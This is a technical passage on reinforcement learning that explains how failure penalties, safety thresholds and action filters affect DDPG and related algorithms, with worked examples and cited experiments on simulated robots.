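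Their derivation assumes that every reward before failure lies between r_min and r_max. It also assumes that an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps whatever the controller does, and that the system then stays failed permanently and receives a reward of −C at every step.

At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and then loses C on every step. The discounted return is at most

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

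A safe action leaves the controller able to avoid failure for ever. Even if it earns the lowest possible reward throughout, its return is r_min / (1 − γ). Every safe action is better than every unsafe one if the first quantity is smaller than the second:

r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ < r_min

Solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the per-step penalty C must exceed 0.106 when failure follows within 10 steps and 1.73 when it can take 100. These values are small because the penalty repeats at every step after failure, forever. A program that ends the episode at failure must subtract the whole amount at once, C / (1 − γ), which is 10.6 points in the first case and 173 in the second. Confusing the two forms makes the penalty wrong by a factor of 100.

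For the cart-pole, the bound is far above 100. The highest reward is zero, and the lowest is about −7.3, when the pole is hanging, the cart is at the edge of the track and the motor is at full force. If a cart that can no longer stop always leaves the track within half a second, or 25 steps, C must exceed 9.4, which corresponds to a single penalty of about 940. A penalty this large is sufficient but not necessary, because the bound assumes that the safe alternative is to stay at the edge forever with the motor at full force, and any sensible controller does better.

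Thomas and colleagues used the formula in a training algorithm based on SAC. The algorithm learns a model of the system, uses it to predict short sequences of future steps, and applies the penalty to predicted failures. During training, it recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. On four simulated robots, it achieved competitive rewards with fewer safety violations than several other methods. Since the learned model also helps predict failures, the comparison doesn't show how much the size of the penalty contributed.

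Thomas and colleagues guessed the value of H. They tried 5 and 10 steps, found 10 slightly better and used it for all four robots. If some doomed state took 100 steps to fail, the penalty calculated for 10 would be about 16 times too small for the guarantee to hold. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent instead estimates the penalty itself while it learns.

### The viability kernel and the threshold theorem

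The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure forever. For the unstable system from the effort calculations, x' = 1.1x + u, the kernel runs from −10 to 10 if the push u is limited to between −1 and 1. Without a push, the error at x = 10 would grow by 1 in the next step, and a full push exactly cancels that growth. Beyond 10, even a full push is too weak.

Suppose that failure means a distance of more than 20. At x = 11, the system has not yet failed, but it will within 25 steps, however hard the motor pushes. At x = 9.5, the controller can still prevent failure. Without a push, the next state is 10.45, which is outside the kernel, so doing nothing is an unsafe action. Any push of at least 0.45 towards the target is safe.

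*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, there is a finite threshold p* for the failure penalty. With any penalty above p*, every optimal controller avoids failure whenever possible by staying inside the kernel. It also earns as much task reward as the best controller under a strict safety constraint.

A larger failure penalty doesn't change this result. The optimal controller never fails from a state inside the kernel, so it never incurs the penalty, and its return is the same whether the penalty is a thousand points or a million. The effort penalty does affect its return, because a controller has to use some effort to balance anything.

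In continuous time, the threshold is

p* = (Rτ − V)e^(T/τ) − Rτ

Here R is the highest reward per unit of time outside the kernel, and V is the lowest return that the best safe controller gets from any state inside it. T is the longest time between leaving the kernel and failing. The planning horizon τ is the time over which a reward's weight falls to 37%, or about 100 steps when γ = 0.99. The factor e^(T/τ) is the continuous form of the 1/γᴴ in the bound by Thomas and colleagues. Discounting reduces the penalty's weight in the decision that caused the failure by this factor, so the penalty has to be larger by the same factor.

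Massiani and colleagues work through an example of a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per second on the shelf, except at the far end, where it loses nothing. If it drives over the near edge, it gains 1 point per second while it falls, and then it hits the ground and breaks. The reward is deliberately bad, since it favours falling. With a horizon of one second and a shelf that takes five seconds to cross, their formula gives these thresholds:

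- A fall of one second needs a penalty above 4.4.
- A fall of two seconds needs a penalty above 13.7.
- A fall of five seconds needs a penalty above 295.

Shortening the horizon has the same effect as lengthening the fall. With a one-second fall and a 0.1-second horizon, the threshold is about 4,400.

A longer horizon is not always better, however. If the controller loses points while it is safe, a longer horizon counts more of those losses and makes an early end more attractive. The bound by Thomas and colleagues shows both effects. The following table gives the single penalty that suffices when failure follows within ten steps:

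| Discount factor γ | Rewards between 0 and 1 | Rewards between −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,046 | 2,048 |
| 0.9 | 18.7 | 28.7 |
| 0.99 | 10.6 | 111 |
| 0.999 | 10.1 | 1,010 |

With positive rewards, the sufficient penalty falls towards 10 as the horizon grows, because a controller that can no longer avoid failure can collect at most ten more points. With negative rewards, it falls and then rises again. The two columns differ by 1 / (1 − γ), the value of adding one point to every step. The cart-pole belongs in the right-hand column, so increasing its discount factor alone to 0.999 would raise the break-even penalty for a hanging pole from 493 to about 4,930.

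### What the task reward adds to the threshold

The penalty required can depend as much on the rest of the reward as on the horizon. Massiani and colleagues computed exact thresholds for a simplified satellite that fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. The satellite makes one decision per second, and γ = 0.6 gives it a very short horizon. They compared three rewards meant to produce much the same behaviour.

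If the satellite earns one point for resting at the target orbit and zero everywhere else, any penalty above zero is large enough. A satellite that can no longer avoid failure can never come to rest there, so it cannot earn any reward to offset the penalty.

The second reward gives one point whenever the satellite is within one unit of the target distance, whatever its speed. The threshold rises to 111 because a satellite that is moving too fast to be saved can collect points as it passes through the target zone.

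The third reward function subtracts a point for moving too fast and a further amount for using the thruster. Its penalty threshold is 136. Saving the satellite can require both speed and thrust, so unless the penalty is large enough, some states inside the kernel have lower values than states from which failure is certain.

Rewards like the last two are common because a reward given only at the exact goal gives a learning algorithm little feedback. Like the satellite's third reward, the cart-pole's task and effort terms subtract points in safe states. An engineer who adds such a term, or increases the weight of an existing one, may also need a larger penalty for failure.

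Massiani and colleagues also conclude from the factor e^(T/τ) that, if one bad event inevitably leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. For the car and the pedestrian, the reward could subtract points as soon as the stopping distance exceeds the gap, rather than at the collision. In the example with rewards between 0 and 1, applying the penalty 10 steps after the unsafe action instead of 100 reduces the sufficient penalty from 173 to 10.6. This requires some knowledge of the dynamics, such as how quickly the car can brake.

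### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Random disturbances shrink the set of safe states. In the system x' = 1.1x + u, disturbances of up to 0.5 per step halve it, because the maximum control input is then guaranteed to contain the error only up to x = 5. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to carry over to this smaller set. If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no state is certain to stay safe, and the designer has to decide how much risk to tolerate. A fixed penalty handles that tradeoff poorly.

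The theorem also requires an upper limit on the time to failure, and many simple models have none. The example fails in 25 steps from x = 11, in 73 from x = 10.01 and in 170 from x = 10.000001. The time to failure grows without bound as the starting state approaches the edge of the kernel, so no single T covers every state and the formula gives no finite threshold. A finite penalty might still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Massiani and colleagues argue that real machines do fail within a bounded time and that the smooth equations are misleading about this. Their satellite calculation meets the condition because it divides the states into a finite grid.

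The hardest condition for DDPG to meet is that the solution must be exact. The proof compares the true values of states inside and outside the kernel. A neural critic estimates both with the same weights, so an update for a failed state can also change the estimate for a safe one nearby. The true value may drop suddenly near the edge of the kernel, and a network tends to smooth such a drop. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis does not hold for neural networks and leave open whether any finite penalty is enough.

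In *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026) trained TD3 controllers to steer a one-tenth-scale rally car around obstacles. The reward subtracted 1,000 points for breaking a constraint, a number they chose by rule of thumb. A car ten metres from its goal lost about one point per step for the distance, so the penalty was about 1,000 times as large as that loss.

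The trained controllers still broke a constraint in 7% of 100 simulated courses with scattered obstacles and in 16% of 100 courses with dead ends. On a real car, the rate was 15% over 20 courses. The rate rose to 30% when Polevoy and colleagues trained a controller with the wrong distance between the axles.

These failures could have happened even if a penalty of 1,000 was large enough. The car could detect only the obstacles in its line of sight, its motion was partly random, and the real sensor was noisier than the simulated one, so even an exact solution might have failed on some of the same courses. But a penalty that seems ample in theory did not make the trained controllers reliable, and a larger one might not have helped, because several of the theorem's conditions did not hold.

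### Why a safe controller may keep no distance from danger

Even where the theorem holds, the best controller runs along the edge of the kernel if the task reward is highest there. The penalty lowers the value of states outside the kernel but does not affect states inside it, even those very close to the edge.

Suppose the system x' = 1.1x + u earns more reward the closer it gets to x = 15. It cannot stay there, because the kernel ends at x = 10. The best safe controller moves the system to exactly 10 and holds it there with maximum control effort. Any outward disturbance, however small, then makes failure inevitable. A larger penalty would not keep the controller farther from this boundary, because the controller never fails when there are no disturbances.

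Exploration noise does little to teach a DDPG controller to keep its distance from failure. The noise will sometimes cause failures during training, but the critic's target uses the actor's next action without noise, so the value estimates mostly leave out that risk. A classic grid problem shows the effect. An agent has to get past a cliff, and each step loses a point, so the shortest path runs along the edge. An algorithm that evaluates its own noisy behaviour learns to keep back from the edge, while Q-learning, which assumes the best action at every later step, learns to walk along it. DDPG resembles Q-learning in this respect. TD3 adds noise to the action in its target, which should favour some distance from the edge.

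*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies a different source of safety margins, the entropy bonus in algorithms such as SAC. Entropy measures how random a policy's choice of action is. SAC maximises the return plus the policy's entropy multiplied by a weight α, called the temperature. SAC's designers added the bonus mainly to encourage exploration.

The entropy bonus acts like a penalty for being near danger. On an open grid, a walker can choose among four directions, so the highest entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. Beside the cliff, only three directions are safe, so the highest entropy for a safe policy is ln 3, or 1.10. Each step along the edge therefore reduces the bonus by up to 0.29α. Squares one step further back also lose some entropy, because a random move from there can lead to the edge. In the grid experiment, as α rose, the most likely path moved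 further from the cliff and took longer to reach the goal.

Massiani and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained SAC on a pendulum that starts upright. The reward favoured leaning at 40 degrees, an angle at which the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum, and falling past 90 degrees incurred a penalty of 90. All the controllers leaned towards the target without falling, but those trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright. The team then added random disturbances absent from training and ran 100 episodes per temperature, always using the policy's most likely action. Controllers trained at higher temperatures withstood much stronger disturbances.

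A one-legged hopping robot with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy postures also became more robust at higher temperatures, but it hopped more slowly. In some cases it stood still and collected the reward for staying upright, much like the walking robots whose survival bonus was too large. Such a safety margin lowers the task reward, and too high a temperature can stop the robot from doing the task at all.

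The entropy bonus also changes the threshold theorem. An entropy-maximising policy gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty makes the probability of unsafe actions as small as the designer likes. Above some finite penalty, the policy's most likely action is always safe, and engineers usually deploy that action after training. The necessary penalty depends on the temperature, because at any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature makes the policy unsafe again.

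The theorem covers only the effect of the penalty. The evidence linking entropy to resistance to disturbances comes from experiments with a grid, a pendulum and a hopper, and the team leaves a precise proof to future work. The result also doesn't apply directly to DDPG, because its deterministic policy has no entropy to reward.

With DDPG, the designer has to build the safety margin into the reward or the training conditions. One way is to start the penalty before the real danger. For the system x' = 1.1x + u, if the penalty for each step beyond x = 8 is large enough, the best controller stops at 8 instead of 10 and can then recover from a single gust of almost 2. Episodes should continue past 8, because if they ended there, training would contain no examples of how to get back from 9, and the controller would not learn to recover even though it could.

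## What does a large penalty do to the actor and critic during training?

A large penalty can disturb the learning of both the critic and the actor. DDPG's critic has to learn the penalty from sampled records, using the same weights that estimate everything else, and the actor then follows the slope of the critic's estimates. If the values were exact, raising a penalty that is already large enough would in theory do no harm, because the best controller never incurs it.

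### One failure in a batch of 64

Suppose a cart rolls off the end of the track with its pole hanging down and its motor idle. The reward for that step is about −106, with −6 for the pole and the position and −100 for the failure. The episode ends there, so the critic's target equals that reward. If the critic currently estimates −6 for this step, its error is about 100.

Suppose the program draws this record in a batch of 64 and the other 63 records have errors of size 1. The failure's squared error is 10,000 and the others add up to 63, so the failure makes up 99.4% of the loss. Its share of the update is smaller, because the gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error itself. If the other errors are randomly positive or negative, they mostly cancel and leave a total of about 8, so the failure still has about 12 times as much influence as the rest of the batch.

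Because the network generalises, this update also lowers the estimates for nearby states in which the cart could still have braked. Later batches without failures raise them again. Over many updates, the estimates come to weight the failure correctly, but those near the edge can swing widely before then.

Early in training, when the cart might leave the track every 150 steps, about 35% of batches contain a failure. The share falls to about 5% when one record in 1,250 is a failure, and to 0.6% when one in 10,000 is. A full buffer discards its oldest records, so if the controller stops failing, the buffer eventually no longer contains any failures, and the critic's estimates for them may drift.

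A large penalty can also shrink the updates from batches that contain no failures. Lillicrap and colleagues trained both networks with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Suppose that 5% of batches contain a failure the critic does not yet predict. With a penalty of 100, the typical gradient is about three times as large, so ordinary batches move the weights only a third as far. With a penalty of 1,000, they move them less than 4% as far. This effect fades as the critic learns to predict failures, probably last near the edge of the track, where the true value drops by about 100 points over a short distance.

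### How the penalty reaches the mistake that caused it

The mistake that sent the cart off the track may have come 25 steps earlier, and the record of that step contains only an ordinary reward. The critic's targets carry the penalty back one step at a time, reducing it by 1% at each step, so about 78 of the 100 points remain after 25 steps.

The target networks slow this process. With τ = 0.001, a change in the critic takes about 1,000 updates on average to reach the copy that supplies the targets. If this delay applied in full at each of the 25 steps, the penalty would take about 25,000 updates to arrive, or 20 full episodes at one update per step. Generalisation between neighbouring states can shorten the delay. Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledged that target networks delay learning but found that the gain in stability greatly outweighed this.

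A small difference between the critic's estimate and its target can be misleading until the penalty has propagated back to that estimate. Two steps from the edge, for example, the estimate may be about 100 points too high and still almost match its target, because the target is computed from another estimate that also leaves out the penalty.

### Clipping and rescaling

Gradient clipping scales down any update that exceeds a set length. If the limit suits ordinary batches, a batch containing one failure might produce an update 12 times too long, and clipping would divide the whole update by 12. This prevents a sudden large change in the weights, but the failure still determines most of the update's direction, and the other 63 records in the batch lose most of their influence.

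Another option is to limit the influence of each record with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. However, this can hide rare failures. Suppose an action has a return of −100 in 10% of cases and zero otherwise. A critic trained with a squared loss would learn the expected return of −10, but one trained with a Huber loss with a threshold of 1 would learn −0.11. In a deterministic simulator, the same action always has the same result, so the cap mainly slows learning. On a real machine, with random disturbances and noisy sensors, it could remove most of the penalty from the critic's estimate.

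Clipping rewards changes the task. If rewards on the cart-pole could not fall below −5, leaving the track would be penalized barely more than one step with the pole hanging down.

Reward scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same number, leaves the best policy unchanged. A scale of 0.1 turns a penalty of 100 into 10 but also divides the task and effort terms by ten. Scaling still affects training, probably because the critic's outputs start near zero and Adam's steps are about the same size at any scale, so the critic takes longer to reach large values. At very small scales, the differences between good and bad actions can be smaller than the critic's errors. If an engineer scaled a penalty of 1,000 down to 10, a pole leaning by 0.2 radians would reduce the reward by only 0.0002 points per step.

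*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested DDPG at several reward scales, with five training runs each. On the two-legged running task, DDPG failed to learn at scales below 0.01, while scales of 1 and 10 often worked well. The best scale depended on the task and on whether the network used layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. Earlier papers had reported 0.1 as the best scale for DDPG, but *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found much higher returns on the same running task with no scaling.

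Henderson and colleagues recommend tuning the reward scale for each task. Their experiments scaled the whole reward, so they don't show what happens when only the penalty grows. Layer normalisation is still used to stabilise training. For example, *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds it to SAC to steady a critic that learns from its own estimates.

### A critic that blurs the boundary

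A simple made-up example shows how a large penalty can make an actor too cautious. The controller chooses one number, a. The payoff is a for any action up to 1 and a − P beyond it, so with a large penalty P the best action is exactly 1. Suppose that the critic cannot represent the sudden drop and learns a smooth version instead:

Q(a) = a − P / (1 + exp(−(a − 1)/0.05))

About 90% of the drop now lies between 0.85 and 1.15. The actor increases a until the slope of Q is zero, where the extra reward from a slightly larger action equals the increase in the blurred penalty. Beyond the drop, the slope becomes positive again.

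| Penalty P | The actor settles at | Payoff lost | The slope points outwards beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 26% | 1.26 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 38% | 1.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 50% | 1.50 |

Every tenfold increase in the penalty lowers the actor's chosen action by another 0.12, although all actions up to 1 are safe. The size of this safety margin also depends on the blur. With a penalty of 100 and a blur of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the action would settle at 0.91. The margin might be useful on a real machine with disturbances, but the designer does not choose its size and cannot easily predict it.

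An actor that starts on the unsafe side may never return to the safe side. With P = 100, an action of 1.5 has a net reward of −98.5, but the slope there is positive because 1.6 is slightly better. Each update therefore raises the action until it reaches its upper limit. Even if exploration noise produces safe actions and the critic learns their value correctly, the actor doesn't benefit, because its update uses only the slope at its own current output.

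When P = 100, the slope is −499 at the boundary and about +1 well inside the safe range. One state near a boundary can therefore dominate the actor's update for a whole batch, much as one failure dominates the critic's.

In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) describe similar problems with penalty methods in general. They write that these methods need carefully tuned, often large penalties, and that poor tuning produces either overly cautious policies or persistent violations. They also argue that a correction of fixed strength can overshoot where the safety cost changes steeply.

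DDPG appeared overly cautious when controlling a one-legged hopping robot with a survival bonus. Henderson and colleagues found that it learned mainly to survive until the time limit, scoring 1,632 on average, while TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, scored 2,965. On the running task, where the dynamics are more stable, DDPG scored 5,037 and beat all three other algorithms. Henderson and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration noise, which makes the hopper fall suddenly, so its returns are hard to estimate. A blurred critic may also have contributed, but they did not test for it.

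### Flat and graded penalties

The example uses a flat penalty, which is the same however far the action goes past the limit. A graded penalty grows with that distance. Suppose the controller loses c points for every unit beyond 1. If c is above 1, the true payoff falls steadily on the unsafe side, so the slope there always points back towards safety.

With the same blur as before, the actor settles at 1 − 0.05 × ln(c − 1), which is exactly 1 for c = 2, 0.89 for c = 10 and 0.77 for c = 100. A very steep graded penalty therefore also causes unnecessary caution, but a moderate one does not. The actor does not get stuck on the unsafe side, wherever it starts.

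A proportional penalty takes away very little for small violations. With c = 2, an action of 1.1 still has a payoff of 0.9, which is misleading if crossing the limit breaks the machine. The penalty must also rise faster than the task reward. If each unit of action earned 3 points instead of 1, a penalty of 2 per unit would still leave a net gain of 1, so the actor would learn to choose the largest action available.

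A designer can keep the flat penalty at the true limit and add a graded penalty that starts before it. In the example, a graded penalty of 2 per unit starting at 0.6 puts the best action at 0.6, where the blurred flat penalty has almost no effect unless it is very large. The designer can then set the margin directly by choosing where the graded penalty starts.

The cart-pole needs a graded penalty inside the track because the episode ends at the edge. The existing task term is too weak, since moving from 3 to 3.5 metres off-centre lowers the reward by only about 0.3 points per step.

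### When the critic has no slope

A flat penalty or a one-off reward can also leave the actor with no signal for which way to change its actions. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, demonstrated this on a deliberately trivial task. The controller starts at zero on a line and can move up to 0.1 left or right at each step. Any step that takes it below zero earns the reward and ends the episode, so even a tiny first step to the left succeeds.

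DDPG with its usual exploration noise solved the task in only 94% of runs. Matheron and colleagues then replaced 10% of the actions with random ones so that every run regularly found the reward, but about 1% of runs still hadn't solved the task after 100,000 steps. In all the failed runs, the actor moved right at full strength in every state.

Once the actor always moves right, the critic correctly learns that moving slightly less far right still earns nothing. Its estimate is zero for all actions near the actor's choice, so the slope there is zero and the actor stops changing. The rewards in the buffer raise the estimate only for actions that immediately take the agent below position zero, and the actor's updates never use the slope at those actions. Matheron and colleagues switched to perfect exploration after 20,000 steps, but the runs that were already stuck did not recover.

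Runs that happened to find the reward in their first 50 steps always succeeded. The success rate fell to 87% among runs that had not found it by step 1,600.

In about half of the runs, the actor drifted to the right before finding the reward, but most of those runs recovered. Matheron and colleagues explain that a neural network critic usually smooths a jump in value into a slope, which can lead the actor towards the reward. In the failed runs, the critic had instead produced a dip between the actor's choice and the reward, so the actor stayed at a local maximum.

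A failure penalty can leave the actor stuck in the same way, as with the cart that no force can stop. The cart-pole's task term helps because it changes whenever the angle or position changes.

Matheron and colleagues suggest denser rewards as one remedy, but they did not test them and warn that such rewards can change which policy is best. They tested a version of DDPG that samples 100 actions and trains the actor towards the one with the highest estimated value. This version quickly reached a 100% success rate, as did SAC. They expect TD3 to have the same problem as DDPG because it uses the same actor update.

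### Actors stuck at full force

DDPG actors usually end in a tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. On the cart-pole, multiplying this value by 15 gives the force in newtons. When the input to tanh is 0, a small change in it changes the output by the same amount. At an input of 3, the output changes by only about 1% as much, and at 5 by only about 0.02%. If the critic's slope points in the same direction for long enough, the output saturates, and later corrections have almost no effect.

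A penalty can start this process by pushing the actor away from a boundary or, as in the blurred example, farther beyond it. Saturation can also happen without a penalty. When Matheron and colleagues removed all rewards from their task, the actor still quickly drifted to applying full force in one direction.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) ran into this problem when they trained DDPG to play simulated football. The controller had to choose an action, such as a dash or a kick, and set its power between 0 and 100. Without enforced limits, the values left their allowed ranges after a few hundred updates and kept growing.

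They compared three remedies, training two agents with each for 3 million updates. With a tanh function, the outputs soon saturated, and the agents repeated the same action at the same extreme settings. A second method, which ignored any gradient that would push a value past its limit, also failed, and one agent output a dash with a power of 120.

Only the third method, inverting gradients, worked. It weakens a push towards a limit as the value gets closer and reverses the push once the value is past the limit. At a power of 90, it multiplies an upward push by 0.1 and a downward push by 0.9. At 120, it multiplies an upward push by −0.2, which brings the power back down. Both agents learned to score, and so did five more that Hausknecht and Stone trained afterwards. The comparison is small and covers only one task, and DDPG has worked with tanh outputs on many others.

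An engineer can plot the actor's output across many states to tell this fault from bang-bang control, in which full force is the best choice. A working bang-bang controller switches the direction of its force as the pole swings, but in the failed runs on both tasks, the actor gave the same extreme output in nearly every state.

### Overestimated values can cancel a penalty

Small overestimates in DDPG's critic can add up to the size of a large penalty. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that the critic's estimate equals the expected return minus the discounted sum of its future errors, where an error is the target minus the estimate. If the estimate is 1 point above its target at every step, the total overestimate at γ = 0.99 is 100 points. On the cart-pole, that would cancel the whole penalty for leaving the track.

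The actor's learning makes this worse. On the hopping robot, Fujimoto and colleagues found that the critic's estimates stabilized when they kept the actor fixed, even without slowly updated target networks. When the actor learned from those estimates, fast-changing targets made them diverge. The risk is probably greatest near a large penalty, because even a 10% error in a 100-point drop outweighs two steps of hanging on the cart-pole.

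TD3's second critic reduces this risk. Removing it lowered TD3's score from 3,305 to 1,837 on the hopper and from 4,185 to 850 on the four-legged robot, but raised the score slightly on the running task.

TD3 adds noise to the next action when computing the critic's target, so a penalty can lower the target even when the actor's chosen action avoids failure. Suppose that actions range from −1 to 1 and the actor's next action is 0.1 below the point where failure begins. TD3's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so about 31% of draws would cross that point. A penalty of 100 would then lower the average target by about 31 points, while DDPG's target would not fall. Removing the noise lowered TD3's score on the hopper to 2,393, but this score measures task performance and does not show whether the noise also prevents failures when penalties are large.

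### Which records should the actor learn from?

Prioritised experience replay might help the critic learn about failures by drawing them more often. It chooses records with a probability that rises with the size of the critic's error. Suppose one record in 10,000 is a failure with an error of 100 and the rest have errors of 1. If the probability is proportional to the error, 47% of batches of 64 contain the failure, compared with 0.6% under uniform sampling. The method usually reduces this preference by raising each error to a power below 1, and it gives frequently drawn records less weight in the loss.

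Prioritised replay works well for algorithms that choose among a few discrete actions but often does badly with actor-critic methods. In *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022) argue that the problem comes from training the actor on records with large errors. A large error means that the critic's estimate is wrong for the current step, the next step or both, so the critic's slope, which the actor follows, may also be wrong. They trained the critic on records with large errors and the actor on records with small ones, and trained both on a shared set of uniformly drawn records. They also replaced the squared loss, which gives outliers too much influence. Their method beat ordinary prioritised replay on every task they tried.

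However, a small error does not guarantee that the critic's slope is accurate. Errors at successive steps can cancel, and states that inevitably lead to the penalty have small errors until critic updates propagate the penalty back to them. When the penalty is large, selecting records with small errors could therefore train the actor on many states where the critic's estimates do not yet reflect the penalty.

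Lorasdagi, Cicek and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks*, chose the actor's records differently, by drawing several candidate batches and training the actor on the one whose stored actions are closest to what it would do now. The critic trains on a separate prioritised batch. They tested this method with TD3 on six tasks, with ten runs per task.

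Ordinary prioritised replay beat uniform sampling on two tasks, but agents trained with it failed to learn a useful policy on two others, a two-legged walker and a lunar lander. Both tasks subtract 100 points for a fall or crash, while the other four have no such penalty. Lorasdagi and colleagues attribute the failures to unreliable critic estimates in tasks that need precise balance. The large penalty may have made those estimates worse, but nobody tested this by varying the penalty.

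TD3 learned all six tasks when the actor and critic trained on separate batches. It still did so when the critic's batch was sampled uniformly, which suggests that choosing the actor's records mattered more than training the critic on more failures. On the lunar lander, the method only matched uniform sampling. Training took about three times as long as with uniform sampling, even with two candidate batches. The main comparison used the best number of candidate batches for each task.

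### Recent work on separating safety from reward

Two recent papers suggest other ways to limit the damage, although both study offline learning, in which the algorithm learns only from a fixed set of records. *Implicit Constraint-Aware Off-Policy Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalised a critic whenever its estimates broke a known ordering. A penalty weight of 0.01 was too weak to prevent violations. A weight of 10 prevented them but increased the critic's errors and made the policy too pessimistic. A weight that adapted during training gave the best return with no violations. The parallel is only partial because this penalty applied to the critic's estimates rather than to physical failures.

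*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) trains separate critics for reward and safety to avoid the instability of learning everything together. For the safety critic, a violation counts as 25 and a safe state as −1, and a state is considered unsafe if the critic's estimate is positive. The 25 never enters the reward critic's loss, so a rare violation cannot outweigh the small differences in reward that the task depends on.

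## Do penalties or action filters keep DDPG within safety limits?

An action filter sits between the actor and the machine and changes each proposed action only as much as needed to stay within a safety limit. It can correct even an untrained actor's first action, whereas a penalty works only after the critic has learned from failures. In comparisons using DDPG, controllers with filters broke limits much less often than those trained with penalties, but none of these tests tried more than one penalty size on a task. A filter is also only as reliable as its predictions of which actions are safe.

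### Failures during training and afterwards

Calling a controller "safe" can mean that it is safe once trained or that it is safe throughout training. Suppose two controllers are each trained for 10,000 episodes. One fails in each of the first 500 and never again, while the other fails in 1% of episodes throughout, or 100 in total. The first fails five times as often during training but is safer to use afterwards.

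Crashes in a simulator waste only computing time, so an engineer training there may care only about the failure rate after training. On a real machine, each failure during training can break something. A penalty can in principle bring the final failure rate to zero, but it cannot prevent the early failures that the critic learns from. A filter can reduce failures during training, and also afterward if it stays on. If the engineer removes it, safety depends entirely on what the actor has learned.

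### How a filter corrects an action

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built a filter for DDPG around a *safety signal*, a measured quantity that must stay below a limit. It could be the temperature in a data centre or a robot's closeness to a wall. A small neural network g(s) estimates how strongly the action affects the signal in each state:

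c' ≈ c + g(s) · a

Here c is the current signal, c' is the signal one step later, and a is the action. The network's only input is the state, so the prediction is always linear in the action, even if it depends on the state in a complicated way.

The filter looks for the action closest to the actor's proposal μ that keeps the predicted signal at or below the limit C:

minimise ½(a − μ)², subject to c + ga ≤ C

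If the proposal already satisfies the limit, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, the closest permitted action puts the predicted signal exactly at the limit. Introducing a multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives a − μ + λg = 0, or a = μ − λg. Substituting this into c + ga = C gives

λ = (c + gμ − C) / g²

The program calculates this multiplier afresh at every step, and training does not adjust it.

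Suppose the signal is 0.8, the limit is 0.9 and each unit of action raises the signal by 0.4. The actor proposes an action of 0.5, which would bring the signal to 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0. That is 0.1 above the limit, so λ = 0.1 / 0.16 = 0.625, and the corrected action is 0.5 − 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25. The predicted signal is now 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9.

With several motors, g² becomes the sum of the squared sensitivities. If the sensitivities are 0.4 and 0.2 and the actor proposes 0.5 and 0.3, the predicted signal is 0.16 too high and λ is 0.8. The corrected actions are 0.18 and 0.14. The filter changes the first motor's action twice as much because that motor has twice the effect on the signal.

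The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider this reasonable for obstacles because usually only one is nearest, and corners caused no trouble in their tests. A system that often reaches several limits at once needs a more general optimisation program.

They trained the network on 1,000 recorded episodes of random actions for each task, and ten hidden neurons were enough. When they held one random action for a whole episode instead of drawing a new one at every step, the network predicted the signal more accurately but the filter worked less well. They conclude that the variety of the data matters more than the prediction error.

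### Penalties and a filter on four tasks

Dalal and colleagues compared the filter with penalties on two pairs of simulated tasks. In the Ball tasks, the controller sets a ball's velocity and earns up to 1 point per step for keeping it near a target, which jumps to a new place every two seconds. In one version, the ball must stay between 0 and 1 on a line, and in the other, it must stay inside a cube with sides of length 1. In the Spaceship tasks, the controller fires thrusters and earns 1,000 points for reaching a fixed target, with no reward before then. One version has two parallel walls, and the other has four walls in a diamond. An episode ends if the ball leaves its region or the ship's bow touches a wall.

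For the penalty, they set the reward to −1 near the boundaries in Ball and to −1,000 near the walls in Spaceship, both on the same scale as the task rewards. They tried six widths for the penalised margin, from 0.08 to 0.23, with ten random seeds each. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

Many evaluation episodes ended in violations at every margin. The best margin differed by task, and violations followed no clear trend as the margin grew. In Ball, DDPG with the best margin earned more reward and had fewer violations than DDPG without a penalty. In Spaceship, DDPG never learned a reasonable policy without the penalty and did worse with it, earning strongly negative returns.

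With the filter, DDPG had no violations on any task with any seed. It also learned faster and was the only version to learn the Spaceship task. Without the filter, the ship often hit a wall before finding the target, which ended the episode. The filter kept the ship off the walls, so it could wander until it reached the target and then learn how to get there again.

The Spaceship penalty may have encouraged crashes. If it applied at every step inside the margin, as the description suggests, a ship that needed three steps to get clear would lose about 2,970 points, while one that hit the wall on the next step would lose only 1,000. Reaching the target afterwards could earn back at most 1,000, so crashing would score better, just as driving off the track can on the cart-pole. The penalised margins were also large, together covering between 16% and 46% of the 1-unit gap between the parallel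 walls.

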